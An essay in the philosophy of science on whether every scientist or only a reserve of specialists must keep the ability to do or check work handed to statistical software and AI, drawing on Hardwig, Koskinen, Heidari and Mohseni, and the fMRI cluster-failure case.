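# Whether every scientist needs fallback competence, or only some members of the community

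## What fallback competence is and who might need it

Scientists hand much of their work to tools. Statistics packages fit their models, instruments turn raw signals into measurements, and AI systems now write code, search the literature and run whole analyses. Fallback competence is the ability to do such a task, or to check its result, without the tool that normally does it. The people in a scientific community who still have this ability form the reserve for that task. A member of the reserve is a specialist, as opposed to an ordinary user of the tool. The question is how large the reserve has to be and where in the community its members need to work. Perhaps every scientist who relies on a tool should be able to manage without it, or perhaps it is enough for someone in the community to have that ability.

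Few researchers could compute by hand what their statistics software computes for them, and few physicists can derive the results their instruments rely on, yet science has not visibly suffered. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) raise both cases in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* as an objection to their own argument that science must preserve human understanding. The objection is that if science has absorbed these losses, there is little reason to worry about the next one.

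Computing a statistical result by hand, though, is only one kind of competence. The word covers at least four abilities, and someone can have one without the others.

### Four abilities

A small example shows the difference. A researcher has five data points, (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 5), (4, 4) and (5, 5), and wants the straight line that fits them best. The usual method, least squares, picks the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line.

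Someone who remembers the method can fit the line unaided. They average the x values (3) and the y values (4), multiply together each point's two distances from those averages, add up the products to get 6, and divide by the sum of the squared x distances, which is 10. The slope is 0.6. The line has to pass through the averages, so it crosses the y-axis at 4 − 0.6 × 3 = 2.2. "Unaided" means without the tool that normally does the job, so a person who writes a new program to fit the line has the ability just as much as a person who uses a pencil. For a model with forty variables, writing a program is the only realistic way to show it.

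**Checking a result.** The gaps from a correct least-squares line add up to zero, and so do the gaps multiplied by their x values. Anyone who knows these two facts can test a proposed line without remembering how to find one. Suppose a faulty package returns a slope of 0.8 and a starting value of 1.6. The gaps are then −0.4, 0.8, 1.0, −0.8 and −0.6. These add up to zero, but after each is multiplied by its x value they add up to −2, so the line is wrong. A person who knew only the first test would have accepted the line, so the ability to check comes in degrees.

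Many scientific tasks have no such shortcut. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) describes a literature search in which an AI system returns 10 to 50 references after ten minutes. This spares the researcher the preselection, but they still have to read the papers. If the AI system also summarizes those papers, a checker has to compare its claims with the originals, spot any misrepresented findings, and judge whether the synthesis adds anything to the field. In such tasks, the ability to check the work is much closer to the ability to do it.

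**Noticing that a result looks wrong.** If the package had returned a slope of −0.6, nobody would have needed arithmetic to notice the error. A glance at a plot would show the line falling while the points climb, and a rough idea of the right answer would also be enough. But a glance would probably not reveal a problem with the slope of 0.8, since that line also climbs and runs through the middle of the points. Noticing also gives the user only a suspicion, which may be mistaken because correct results can look odd too.

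Users notice a wrong result mostly through their knowledge of the subject. An economist who knows nothing about how a software package computes its estimates may still doubt an estimate that people buy more of a product every time its price doubles.

**Knowing whom to ask.** A user who doubts a result but cannot check it can refer it to someone competent to judge it. To do this, the user needs to know who understands the method, who is confident without understanding it, and who is likely to reply. Hardwig (1985) notes in *Epistemic Dependence* that someone who has no way of finding out who the experts are cannot rationally defer to them. He also thinks that people can usually get around this problem in steps. A patient who cannot judge cardiologists can ask a family doctor about them.

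Only doing and checking count as fallback competence in the strict sense. An ordinary user might instead rely on noticing and knowing whom to ask, which help only if a specialist is available.

Using a tool usually doesn't maintain these abilities, because it exercises different ones. In the encyclopedia entry *Cognition, Distributed*, Hutchins argues that a calculator gets the same job done with a different set of skills, although it seems to amplify its user's skill at arithmetic. In his main example, a navigator needs to find the speed of a ship that covers 4,000 yards in 7 minutes. The navigator can do the algebra or use a nomogram, a chart with one scale each for distance, time and speed. A straightedge laid across the two known values crosses the speed scale at about 17 knots. This is quicker than algebra and rules out the mistakes people make in it, but the navigator practises reading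 scales and lining up an edge rather than algebra.

A user who can neither do nor check the task relies on somebody else's reasons for believing the result. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence. Hardwig describes it as one person having good reasons to believe that another person has good reasons to believe a claim. The dependent person can fall short in several ways, some worse than others: they may not have carried out the inquiry, or may be unable to carry it out, assess the evidence, or even understand it. Hardwig thinks he could follow a study of how mass media affect voters, but he is not competent to judge its methods. He lacks the mathematics to read the books and articles that support relativity.

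### Three places

Each of the four abilities can sit in every user, in every team, or somewhere in the community.

In early 2025, the Chesapeake ML-Astro Research Group, an astronomy group that uses machine learning, adopted a rule that requires expertise of every member who uses AI tools to produce text and code. Before using a tool's output, members must be able to answer yes to a short list of questions, including "Do I have the expertise to critically evaluate this output?" Members can't answer yes because a colleague has the expertise. *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (Ntampaka, Burke-Spolaor and colleagues, 2026) reprints the rule.

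Requiring fallback competence of a team is less demanding than requiring it of every member. The same paper describes several imaginary laboratories with different priorities. For the one that gives the highest priority to training scientists, Ntampaka and colleagues want critical knowledge to stay within the research group and not pass to a tool. A group of five can meet that requirement even if only one member knows how the reduction code works. This kind of group work is an example of distributed cognition, in which several people and instruments together perform a cognitive task that none of them performs alone. Magnus (2007), in *Distributed Cognition and the Task of Science*, sets two conditions: the task would count as cognition if a single mind carried it out, and the process that actually carries it out extends beyond any single organism. The standard example is again a ship, where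 several crew members take the bearings of landmarks, another records them, and another plots them on a chart. The crew members at the instruments help compute the ship's position without fully understanding the computation.

The community is the least specific of the three places. An ability that sits "somewhere in the community" may belong to a handful of people at two universities and one software company, whom most users will never meet. How a community's scientists spread themselves over different theories and methods is called the division of cognitive labor. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher 1990) showed that the best spread for the community can differ from the one that results when each scientist chooses rationally as an individual. In Kitcher's invented example, chemists have two methods for finding the structure of a very important molecule. They all sensibly choose the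 more promising one, so nobody tries the other, and the structure remains unknown. Kitcher was writing about rival theories and methods, but the same gap could arise with lapsed skills if no individual scientist had enough reason to keep up a skill, even though doing so would help the field a lot.

Some proposals concern how the community should use the competence it already has. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) notes that AI produces papers faster than people can verify them. It proposes a shared record of what researchers have checked during their ordinary reading, so that the field can direct scarce human checking toward work that is uncertain, consequential or neglected. The proposal assumes that contributors differ in competence, and that checking a theorem and checking a causal analysis require different people.

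### The community view and the individual view

On the community view, relying on a tool is safe if some members of the community keep the competence. Other users may take the tool's results as given because those members can explain, test and object to them. Heidari and Mohseni have recently taken this view. They would let AI do a task as long as the scientific community can still understand and contest the results and keeps the skills to do so. They say that when individual researchers left calculations to statistics software, the understanding usually passed to specialists, toolmakers and teachers, whom others could question.

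On the individual view, each user must be able to check the tool's output, because a specialist at another university does not see that output and cannot correct it. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, writes that when someone works alone with an AI system, "the only evaluator is the person".

Those who hold the individual view differ in how much they require of each scientist. *Research with AI Agents* ties checking to responsibility, since only someone able to check a result can answer for it. *What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (2026) reviews the skills researchers need to work with language models and sorts them into eight competencies. The one that appears most often is enough subject expertise to judge the output, which the review treats as something the individual researcher must have. Zhang (2026), in *Vibe Researching as Wolf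 Coming*, asks for more. Zhang says social scientists should "maintain parallel competence" by doing the delegated tasks themselves from time to time, for instance by running a literature search by hand alongside the AI's, or writing a first draft before reading the AI's. Zhang's reason is that researchers who never do the work can no longer tell whether the AI did it correctly. If that is right, requiring every user to be able to check the work also means requiring every user to keep doing some of it. Outside science, the requirement tends to be more modest. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University quoted in *The AI Deskilling Paradox* in Communications of the ACM, lists the ability to verify a calculation among a few skills that people in general should not give up.

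The two views are less opposed than they look when stated so briefly, because a person can give a different answer for each of the four abilities. Heidari and Mohseni say the skills as a whole need only survive in the community, but that an individual researcher should adopt a method only after understanding it well enough to judge whether it fits the problem, and that beginners should work without AI until they are competent. Kubsch, from the other side, allows that a reader who cannot settle a doubtful claim may take it to someone who can. Assigning each of the four abilities to one of three places gives 81 combinations, many of them silly but quite a few reasonable. One person might want every user to notice trouble and know whom to ask, every team to have a member who can check, and the community to have a few people who could rebuild the analysis from nothing. Another might want every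 user to be able to check, and be content for the ability to do the task to survive in a dozen specialists.

### A community of 1,000 users

To compare these answers, suppose that 1,000 scientists use the same analysis tool. Of these, 20 can check its output and the other 980 cannot. The 20 use the tool for their own research like everyone else, and checking it is not their job.

Suppose also that each of the 20 people able to check has a 10% chance of catching a given error when they meet it in routine work. The figure is set low because people who could check a result mostly don't, since they are busy, the output looks fine and the tool was right last time. The chance would be much higher if one of them audited a single result. Assume for now that each person's chance of catching the error doesn't depend on whether the others catch it.

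The number of people in this community who need fallback competence depends on whether every user, every team, or only somebody in the community must be able to check. If every user must be able to, the community is 980 people short. If every team must have a checker and the scientists work in teams of five, there are 200 teams. The 20 specialists can cover at most 20 of them, and fewer if some specialists work together, as people with the same specialty often do. Even 200 specialists would be enough only if each were on a different team. If somebody in the community must be able to check, the community already meets the requirement, and would still meet it if 19 of the 20 specialists retired.

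The example doesn't specify how well the other 980 can spot an odd result, or whether they know who the 20 are. It also doesn't specify whether the error is in the tool itself, where all 1,000 users will encounter it, or in one user's output, which none of the 20 has any reason to look at.

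## Whether a scientist may rely on what only others can check

In the community of 1,000, the 980 users who cannot check the tool keep publishing its output. If scientists may believe only what they can check themselves, all 980 are at fault, however good the 20 specialists are. The community view therefore needs a defence of believing things on other people's evidence. Hardwig's defence started the current discussion among philosophers of science.

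### Reasons at second hand

Suppose A has studied laetrile, a substance once sold as a cancer cure, and found that it doesn't work. B has not read the studies and could not judge them, but has good reasons to think that A knows the field and has done the research. Hardwig argues that B then has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons for this conclusion, and that this makes it rational for B to believe that laetrile doesn't work.

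B's reasons are odd because they concern A and have no bearing on the drug. The case against laetrile doesn't get stronger when B hears of A's studies. If a third researcher presents evidence that laetrile works, A's studies count against that evidence, but B's high opinion of A does not. B may believe A because a family doctor vouches for A, and the doctor may be relying on a colleague, but such a chain of vouching cannot establish anything about laetrile unless it ends with someone who has the evidence.

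Hardwig thinks B should accept A's claim without being able to check it, mainly because the alternative is worse. In a complex culture, people collectively know far more that bears on a given belief than any one of them could learn. If second-hand reasons counted for nothing, then the more a culture knew, the less rational its members would be. A person who insisted on checking everything would also end up with cruder beliefs, because they would be relying on their own hurried efforts instead of other people's years of research. Hardwig accepts the drawback that when B objects to A's claim, only people with A's expertise can judge the objection. B can still refuse to believe an expert who seems to be lying, biased or covering for colleagues.

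Kubsch also begins from work divided among many people and instruments, but reaches the more demanding conclusion that each participant has to evaluate the others, since all of them err at least sometimes. Hardwig could agree if evaluating a source means asking whether it is competent and honest. If it means judging the result itself, B cannot do it, and neither can most scientists for most of the results they use.

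Hardwig's main example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. The experiment was one of a series that cost perhaps $10 million. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups then went through more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 interesting events and isolated 47 that involved the short-lived charmed particles they were looking for. One group of 40 physicists and technicians spent about 60 person-years on a third of the data. Many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in their own paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none of them could have revised the theory in light of the result. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither the theorists nor the experimentalists could have built the equipment.

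Hardwig reduces this kind of work to a small network:

- A has evidence for m.
- B has evidence for n.
- C takes m from A, and knows that if m is true, so is o.
- D takes n from B and o from C, and knows that if both are true, so is p.
- E takes p from D.

Nobody in the network holds all the evidence for p, and Hardwig offers two answers to whether anybody knows it. Either D and E know p vicariously, without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or only the five of them together know it, and the most E can properly say is "we know". Hardwig suspects that the second answer is easier to accept because it preserves the old idea that whoever knows something must understand it and have the evidence.

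The choice between these answers makes little difference to fallback competence, because both require A, B, C and D. If A never had any evidence for m, the beliefs of C, D and E lose their support. The argument therefore requires only one competent person for each step. For the tool with 1,000 users, one specialist would be as good as 20, and that specialist could be anywhere.

It does require the specialist to have done the checking, though. B relies on A because A has done the research, and the ability to do it would not have been enough. If twenty people could test the tool but none of them has, the other 980 have nothing to rely on.

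Users may find it hard to tell whether anyone has checked. Miller, in *Why (Some) Knowledge Is the Property of a Community*, illustrates this with two newspaper readers. In 1919 the astronomer Arthur Eddington announced that photographs of a solar eclipse had confirmed Einstein's theory of gravity against Newton's. Miller sides with historians who argue that Eddington threw out eighteen photographic plates without a scientific reason, and that the full set favoured Newton. (Another historian defends the exclusion.) Hyde reads the headline and believes Einstein. Jekyll reads the same headline in an imaginary world where the astronomers did the experiment properly. The two have the same evidence and the same true belief, yet Miller holds that only Jekyll has knowledge, because only the experts in Jekyll's world have the evidence they say they have. Users of a statistics package can be in the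 same position. Somebody may have tested the package in one field while everybody in another only assumes that somebody has, and the two cases look the same to users.

### Opaque dependence and the people who police it

The 20 specialists depend on the tool's makers too, but they could examine the makers' work if they had to. Wagenknecht (2014), in *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice*, calls a scientist's dependence on a colleague opaque if she lacks the expertise to do the colleague's part of the work herself and to assess it thoroughly, and translucent if she has that expertise, as the specialists do. Many cases fall in between. For example, a biologist who has taken one statistics course may follow a colleague's regression but be unable to say whether it was the right one to run.

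Opaque dependence would be reckless if nothing kept experts honest and careful. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes a position shared by philosophers since Hardwig and calls it the necessary trust view. On this view, scientists have to trust their colleagues because they cannot double-check everything their colleagues do. Trust here means more than expecting good results, as a climber does of a rope. Scientists count on their colleagues not to fake data or work carelessly, and are betrayed if they do. Communities try to limit the need for such trust by training their members, reviewing papers before publication, and expecting researchers to document their work so that another expert can check it later.

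Relying on reviewers and trainers also means trusting people whose work an outsider can rarely check. Koskinen quotes the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, who says that we depend on a "wide network of people who 'police' our epistemic communities". This gives some reason to doubt that a single specialist is enough. Hardwig remarks that bias and bad faith matter less among peers, because peers can test one another's arguments and will find the culprit out. A lone specialist has no peers to do this. The other 999 users could still have good reasons to believe that person, but those reasons would rest on reputation and past results, because nobody else could check the work. Neither Hardwig nor Koskinen says how many specialists are needed, but it seems to follow that two who can read each other's work support the users' trust better than one does.

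The same account covers instruments. A scientist who uses an instrument without understanding it trusts the people who designed and built it, as people who cross a bridge trust its engineers and builders. As Koskinen reconstructs the accepted view, a scientist may use an opaque instrument as long as someone understands how it works, takes responsibility for it, and deserves the scientist's trust. This is close to the community view applied to tools.

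### Tools that nobody fully understands

Koskinen claims that many AI systems fail these conditions because nobody understands them well enough. The philosopher Paul Humphreys had distinguished two kinds of opacity. A process is opaque in the ordinary sense to someone who doesn't understand it but could by learning more. It is essentially opaque to someone who could never know everything relevant about it, given the kind of being they are. Humphreys thought the computations in some scientific simulations had already become too fast and complex for any person or group to follow. Boge and Paul Grünke add a further level, fundamental opacity, for processes that no one at all can know in full. Koskinen's argument requires the AI systems to be essentially opaque to every human being, including their developers.

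If a classifier trained on millions of images is opaque in that sense, its users can find no one who understands it. Koskinen says that scientists then depend on the system itself, much as they used to depend on colleagues, although it cannot be held accountable. This lack of accountability matters most where the system's output depends on value judgments, for instance when there is a trade-off between missed cases and false alarms and no person decided where to set the threshold.

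One of Koskinen's examples is a printed patch that Tom Brown and colleagues designed in 2018. It makes image classifiers label a scene as a toaster, whatever else is in it. Nobody was entirely sure why it worked. Koskinen says a scientist would notice a seagull labelled as a toaster, but might well miss an equally serious mistake that looked less silly. Generative AI makes mistakes of this less obvious kind. Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, describes its "hallucinations" as outputs that are wrong but superficially plausible.

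Where Koskinen is right, training more specialists will not help, since no amount of training produces a person who fully understands the system. But this is a problem only for results that scientists accept because the system produced them. Koskinen allows that an opaque system may suggest hypotheses if scientists then justify them by other means. Similarly, scientists can use results that people can check independently. Anyone who knows the two tests for a least-squares line can confirm that a line is correct without knowing how the software found it.

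Peters (2024) replies in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* that scientists can often do without opaque systems, because simpler models that people can follow frequently perform as well. Where scientists do need opaque systems, Peters argues, Koskinen asks too much of the person who answers for the tool. Taking responsibility for a system might mean understanding everything that leads to its outputs, or it might mean being able to design, monitor and control the system so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably. Developers can do the second even when they cannot do the first.

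Peters has two arguments for the weaker reading. The first is that parents answer for the damage their three-year-old does, even though they don't understand the computations in the child's brain. This is not very convincing, because the parents' duty to pay for a broken window gives nobody a reason to believe what the child says. The second argument is better. Researchers' minds are opaque too, even to the researchers themselves, so if full understanding were necessary, no one could answer for any human scientist's conclusions either.

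Koskinen responds that scientists justify their conclusions in public, however they reached them. A person who sorts data into categories can state the criteria on request, and others can judge them. Peters, in *Living with Uncertainty*, answers with the case of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a scan. She can point to the plaques she saw, describe her training on thousands of scans and cite her record of correct diagnoses. Software can now offer something similar for an AI classifier by highlighting the parts of the image that influenced it most. Developers can test such an explanation by masking those parts and seeing whether the classifier does worse. Peters concedes that these methods may still need much improvement, and proposes degrees of trust, with less for research that uses opaque AI.

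In this exchange, Koskinen and Peters agree more about the need for a reserve of specialists than about trust. Koskinen wants someone who understands the process, while Peters wants developers who can test and correct the system, scientists who help design it, and independent auditors. A field that followed Peters would still need many specialists, but their expertise would be in testing.

### A record of reliability

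Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had already defended the use of opaque simulations in 2018, with a view they called computational reliabilism. As Koskinen reports their view, scientists may rely on a process they cannot follow if they can show that it consistently gives reliable results. The evidence comes from outside the process: checks of the program and its output, tests of whether results hold up when conditions change, the history of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

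A tester can check the line-fitting package without looking inside it, by giving it data for which the right answer is known, such as the five points whose best line has a slope of 0.6. Suppose the package gets 300 such problems right, and that they are a random sample of the kind of problem users bring to it. A package that was wrong 1% of the time would get all 300 right only about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300 is roughly 0.049), so the true error rate is probably below 1%. If the rate were just under 1%, though, around ten of the 1,000 users could each have a wrong result, and they could not tell from the test record that they were the ones affected.

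The sample also has to resemble later cases, which is a point of dispute for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. DeepMind, its developer, has used it to predict more than 200 million structures, whereas the main public archive held about 170,000 in 2020, most of them determined by experiment. *Of Opaque Oracles*, by Ortmann (2025), presents AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample to Koskinen's view. Ortmann argues that scientists can rely on it because careful tests have established its reliability for a given context, and that no one has to understand everything it learned in training. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) objects that ordinary validation cannot establish reliability for proteins whose structure nobody knew beforehand. The paper weakens this objection by assuming that AlphaFold is reliable overall.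 It remains unclear how far success on known proteins carries over to unfamiliar ones.

Other philosophers accept that a good record can justify reliance. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, argues that people may trust an AI system they cannot explain if they have a sound inductive basis for that trust. Duede agrees that scientists can be justified in believing that deep learning models are reliable, but thinks the grounds are of a new kind, different from those for trusting an instrument or an expert.

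Competent people are still needed. Ortmann's own condition is that trustworthy researchers carried out the tests adequately. Hardwig's chain therefore still ends with someone who has evidence, but that evidence is about the tool's performance, and the person may know little about how the tool works.

*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* goes further than Ortmann. The paper argues that a good record alone tells scientists only how likely a result is to be right, just as knowing a lottery's odds doesn't amount to knowing that a particular ticket will lose. Its solution is to suppose that AlphaFold has captured some principle of protein folding, and to count that principle as known to science even though no human can access it. The reserve of people who understand the principle could therefore be empty. But the argument rests mostly on this supposition, and the paper leaves open whether AlphaFold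 found a real principle or a useful shortcut. The argument also depends on science having ways to filter out false results, and people still do much of that filtering.

### Reliance in place of trust

In *Science Without Trust*, Machery (2025) argues against Koskinen's other premise, that science needs trust. Machery defines trusting a colleague's report as assuming that the colleague has good reasons for it, and relying on the colleague as assuming only that they can have good reasons and are trying to. For example, baseball managers rely on hitters who miss more often than they hit, and a lost hiker follows the directions of a stranger who isn't sure of the way, then asks again on meeting someone else.

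Machery grants that scientists trust one another but argues that they don't have to. One senior scientist stopped reviewing a postdoctoral fellow's original data after some exciting early results, and later learned that the fellow had made the data up. Machery says she can keep collaborating if she relies on colleagues where there are real signs of their competence and good intentions. Such reliance differs from trust and leads to different behaviour. Someone who trusts a report believes it, while someone who merely relies on it believes that it may be right and may act on that basis.

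Machery is writing about people, and the idea of "trying" does not carry over easily to a classifier. The argument still bears on the size of the reserve. The hiker who asks again needs a second person to ask. Likewise, a scientist who relies on a specialist without trusting them will want another opinion when the stakes are high, and a community with one specialist cannot provide it. Without trust, users need to assume less about each expert but benefit more from having several.

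### Understanding that the community must keep

In October 2026 Heidari and Mohseni moved the discussion from whether a user may believe a result to what science loses if nobody understands it. They assume, for the sake of argument, that AI is more accurate and less biased than human researchers, so their case doesn't depend on current flaws in AI. They propose a two-part test for handing a research task to AI. First, accountable humans must still judge which questions matter and what findings mean. Second, as mentioned earlier, the scientific community must keep the skills for the task and be able to explain, defend and challenge the results independently.

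The test applies to the community as a whole, so a field passes even if most of its members could not explain a given result, provided that others can. Heidari and Mohseni set a lower limit, however. They argue that understanding spread across a group becomes empty if no member has to grasp anything, so human members must do the grasping, and together they must be able to check and contest the claim. They also want this understanding to be passed on to each new generation, so a single specialist with no students would not satisfy them for long.

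They answer the argument from ordinary dependence by saying that a human expert can answer questions and face criticism, but if no human understands an AI's output, there is no one to question. They grant that reliability of Ortmann's kind may be enough for knowledge, but hold that science also aims at understanding. Part of the reason is practical, since people need understanding to anticipate and diagnose failures. A system that has been accurate may not stay accurate in a new domain, and confirming that it has requires some check that doesn't rely wholly on that system.

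Heidari and Mohseni distinguish the effects of AI from science's earlier losses of understanding. What individual researchers gave up usually passed to other people, whereas AI can take over a task without anyone holding the understanding it displaces. Earlier tools also automated single steps and left people to judge the results, while AI can carry out the whole research cycle, including the criticism that would otherwise expose its mistakes.

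Their historical example is the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in the 1970s with a computer that checked more cases than any person could. Mathematicians argued over whether this was a proof, and came to accept it partly because humans had devised the strategy and could understand the program. An AI-generated proof may come with no strategy that any human understands. The example supports this contrast well, but the claim that understanding "usually" passed to other people generalizes about the history of science and would need many more examples to support it.

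Heidari and Mohseni would let scientists keep results they cannot explain. They call a finding verified if somebody has checked its correctness by accepted methods, such as replication or a formal proof checker, and understood if members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works, and an AI-discovered drug that passes clinical trials could go into use in the same way. They would require papers to say whether any human can explain an AI-found result, and whether the papers' own arguments depend on findings that nobody understands. Funders would pay for research to explain such findings, starting with those whose failure would be harmful or hard to reverse and those on which many others depend. In exceptional emergencies, a democratic decision could let researchers skip understanding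 for the sake of speed, as long as they disclosed this and the results got priority for later study.

This distinction narrows the dispute between Koskinen and the reliabilists. A field whose members can test an AI system but cannot explain its results may have verified findings and use them. It needs people who can explain those findings before it can call them understood. Testing requires expertise too. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) argues that an answer is fragile if it comes without steps that people can survey, and that at the research frontier "somebody very skilled" has to check it.

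The test applies to the community, but many of the practices Heidari and Mohseni recommend are for individuals. They say authors should be able to defend their interpretations and claims without AI, in talks and in replies to reviewers. Beginners would work without AI until they are competent at choosing questions, reading the core literature, carrying out methods, interpreting results, and finding and fixing their own errors. Senior colleagues would judge when beginners are ready to hand over more to AI. In an experiment Heidari and Mohseni cite, people who learned a new programming library with AI assistance later understood its concepts less well and were worse at debugging, and the assistance had not saved them significant time. Since nobody can see whether a student used AI at home, doctoral programmes would test the skill directly, through oral defences and live analyses.

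A student who spends a month on an analysis that AI could finish in an afternoon does so partly for the community, which needs people who can still do it. It is less clear why every student should have to. A field could apparently pass the test by training a tenth of its students this way, if that tenth stayed in research and taught others. Heidari and Mohseni have a further reason to want more students trained, which is that researchers can verify only methods they understand, and someone who cannot program cannot properly check a simulation. Because this reason concerns each researcher's own work, it brings them some way towards the individual view. They also describe their recommendations as defaults that each field may adapt, so a field could require some skills of everyone and others of only a few.

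The burden of maintaining fallback competence falls on junior researchers, who are least able to bear it because they compete for jobs with colleagues who use AI freely. Senior researchers gain more from working with AI than from training students, which is slow. Heidari and Mohseni therefore ask universities to weigh mentoring in hiring and promotion, and funders to accept the time it takes as a legitimate research cost.

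## Which errors one specialist can catch for everyone

The value of training every student to work without AI depends partly on the kind of error the training is meant to catch. A shared fault is in the tool itself and affects many users in the same way, as when a line-fitting package always returns too steep a slope. A use-specific error is in one user's output or use of the tool, and nobody else will encounter it. For example, one user might type 54 instead of 45, and another might ask an AI system to summarize a paper and get a finding that the paper doesn't contain.

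Someone who catches a fault in a shared tool can report it to the tool's makers, who can then fix it for everybody, while catching an error specific to one use of the tool corrects only that result. The two kinds of error also differ in how likely anyone is to catch them.

### Many chances or one

In the community of 1,000 users, a fraction f (here 0.02) can check the tool's output, and each of them has a chance q (here 0.1) of catching an error in routine work. A given use therefore exposes a shared fault with probability fq, or 0.002. The fault goes unnoticed through n uses with probability (1 − fq)^n, so the chance that somebody catches it within n uses is 1 − (1 − fq)^n. That is about 86% for 1,000 uses and 98% for 2,000. The average wait is 1/(fq), or 500 uses.

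Now suppose that each of the 1,000 users has a different error in their own output. Only that user can catch the error, and the probability that they do is again 0.002. On average, the community catches 2 of the 1,000 errors. Doubling the number of users doesn't raise the share caught, because it also doubles the number of errors.

The table shows what happens with other numbers of competent users, keeping q at 10%.

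| Users who can check | Chance of catching a shared fault within 1,000 uses | Average uses until someone catches it | Use-specific errors caught, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 86% | 500 | 2 |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 50 | 20 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10 | 100 |

A single specialist can catch a shared fault for everyone, but at this rate that takes an average of 10,000 uses, all of which produce wrong results. With 20 specialists the average falls to 500 wrong results, and if everyone can check, it falls to 10. So the individual view has an advantage even for shared faults. But the community can get much the same advantage with less effort by asking one specialist to test the tool thoroughly before the other 999 start using it. Testing beforehand can't catch use-specific errors, because they don't exist until someone uses the tool. If everyone can check, they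 catch fifty times as many of these errors as the 20 specialists do, but still miss 900 of the 1,000.

A fault that appears in one use out of ten takes an average of 5,000 uses to catch, ten times as many as a fault that appears every time. But only 500 of those uses go wrong, so the two faults do the same damage.

These figures are based on the assumptions that specialists have some chance of noticing the fault in routine work, that whoever notices it tells the others, and that the others listen. Two faults in real scientific software show how well these assumptions hold.

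### Brain-imaging software

Researchers use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to find which parts of the brain are active during a task. The software divides the brain into many thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and tests each one, so some will look active by chance. To limit these false positives, researchers often first keep only the voxels that pass a threshold, such as p = 0.01, which an inactive voxel would pass one time in a hundred. They then accept a cluster of neighbouring voxels only if it is larger than chance would be likely to produce. If the software calculates the required size correctly, no more than 5% of studies with no real effect will report any clusters.

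Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested whether the three most common packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, kept to that 5%. They analysed public scans of healthy people at rest as if those people had been doing a task, and compared random groups of them with each other. Any difference between two such groups is a false alarm, so the error rate is the share of analyses that report one. They ran about 3 million analyses.

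At the looser threshold of p = 0.01, the packages did badly, with rates as high as 70%. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2017) admitted in *Reply to Cox et al. and Kessler et al* that quoting this figure had given too pessimistic a picture. With one common choice of settings, the rates ran from 13% to 31%, depending on the package. At the stricter threshold of p = 0.001, they were much closer to 5%, though usually still above it.

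Noise at one point in the brain resembles noise nearby, and most of the trouble came from the packages' assumption that this resemblance fades quickly with distance. In real scans it fades more slowly, so large clusters turn up by chance more often than the software allowed for. A looser threshold made the problem worse because it lets through larger clusters. In data from an experiment on words and objects, FSL gave one cluster a p-value of 0.018, which counts as a finding. A permutation test, which estimates chance from the data themselves, gave the same cluster a p-value of 0.249.

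AFNI had also contained an ordinary programming bug for 15 years. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, explain that the program simulated noise to see how large chance clusters get, but its smoothing step weakened the noise near the edges of the simulated brain, which made large clusters too rare. The team found the bug while investigating why AFNI's error rates were higher than the other two packages', and AFNI's developers fixed it in May 2015. The bug was a small part of the problem, although several news outlets concentrated on it. In one example, fixing it lowered the false-alarm rate from 31.0% to 27.1%.

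Specialists found the fault. Eklund and Knutsson worked in biomedical engineering at Linköping University, and Nichols is a statistician who had spent essentially an entire career comparing methods of this kind. Routine use could hardly have revealed the fault, because a false cluster in a single study looks like a real one. Even a specialist would have had almost no chance of noticing it in their own results. In the formula, q was close to zero for everyone, so having more users able to check would have made almost no difference. The excess of false clusters shows up only when somebody runs many analyses in which the right answer is "nothing". Researchers had rarely done this with real scans, probably because scans are expensive, until laboratories began to share them. Eklund and colleagues add that they could not have found the AFNI bug if the program's source code had been secret.

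The first estimate of the damage was far too high. A sentence in the 2016 paper seemed to put all 40,000 published fMRI studies in doubt, and the press repeated the number. In *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), on the NISOx blog, Nichols regretted the sentence and made a rough calculation. About 80% of the 40,000 papers contained original data, 59% of those corrected for multiple tests, 79% of those used clusters, and 24% of those used a threshold of 0.01 or looser. That leaves roughly 3,500 papers. In *Cluster failure revisited*, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) put the figure at about 2,500 out of 23,000. Not all of these papers are wrong, since a strong effect would survive a better test. Nichols also estimated that 13,000 papers had made no correction at all, which is a worse mistake and was not caused by the software.

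Some specialists had known about the weakness for years. Researchers who study brain structure had been advised against the cluster method about 15 years earlier, because the smoothness of their images varied from place to place. Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, call the failure at low thresholds "well known" and say that the underlying theory predicts it. If so, the reserve had both the competence and the answer, but thousands of users kept using the method as before. The formula assumes that an error is resolved the first time someone catches it. If only half of all catches lead to a warning that users act on, the average wait in the example doubles to 1,000 uses.

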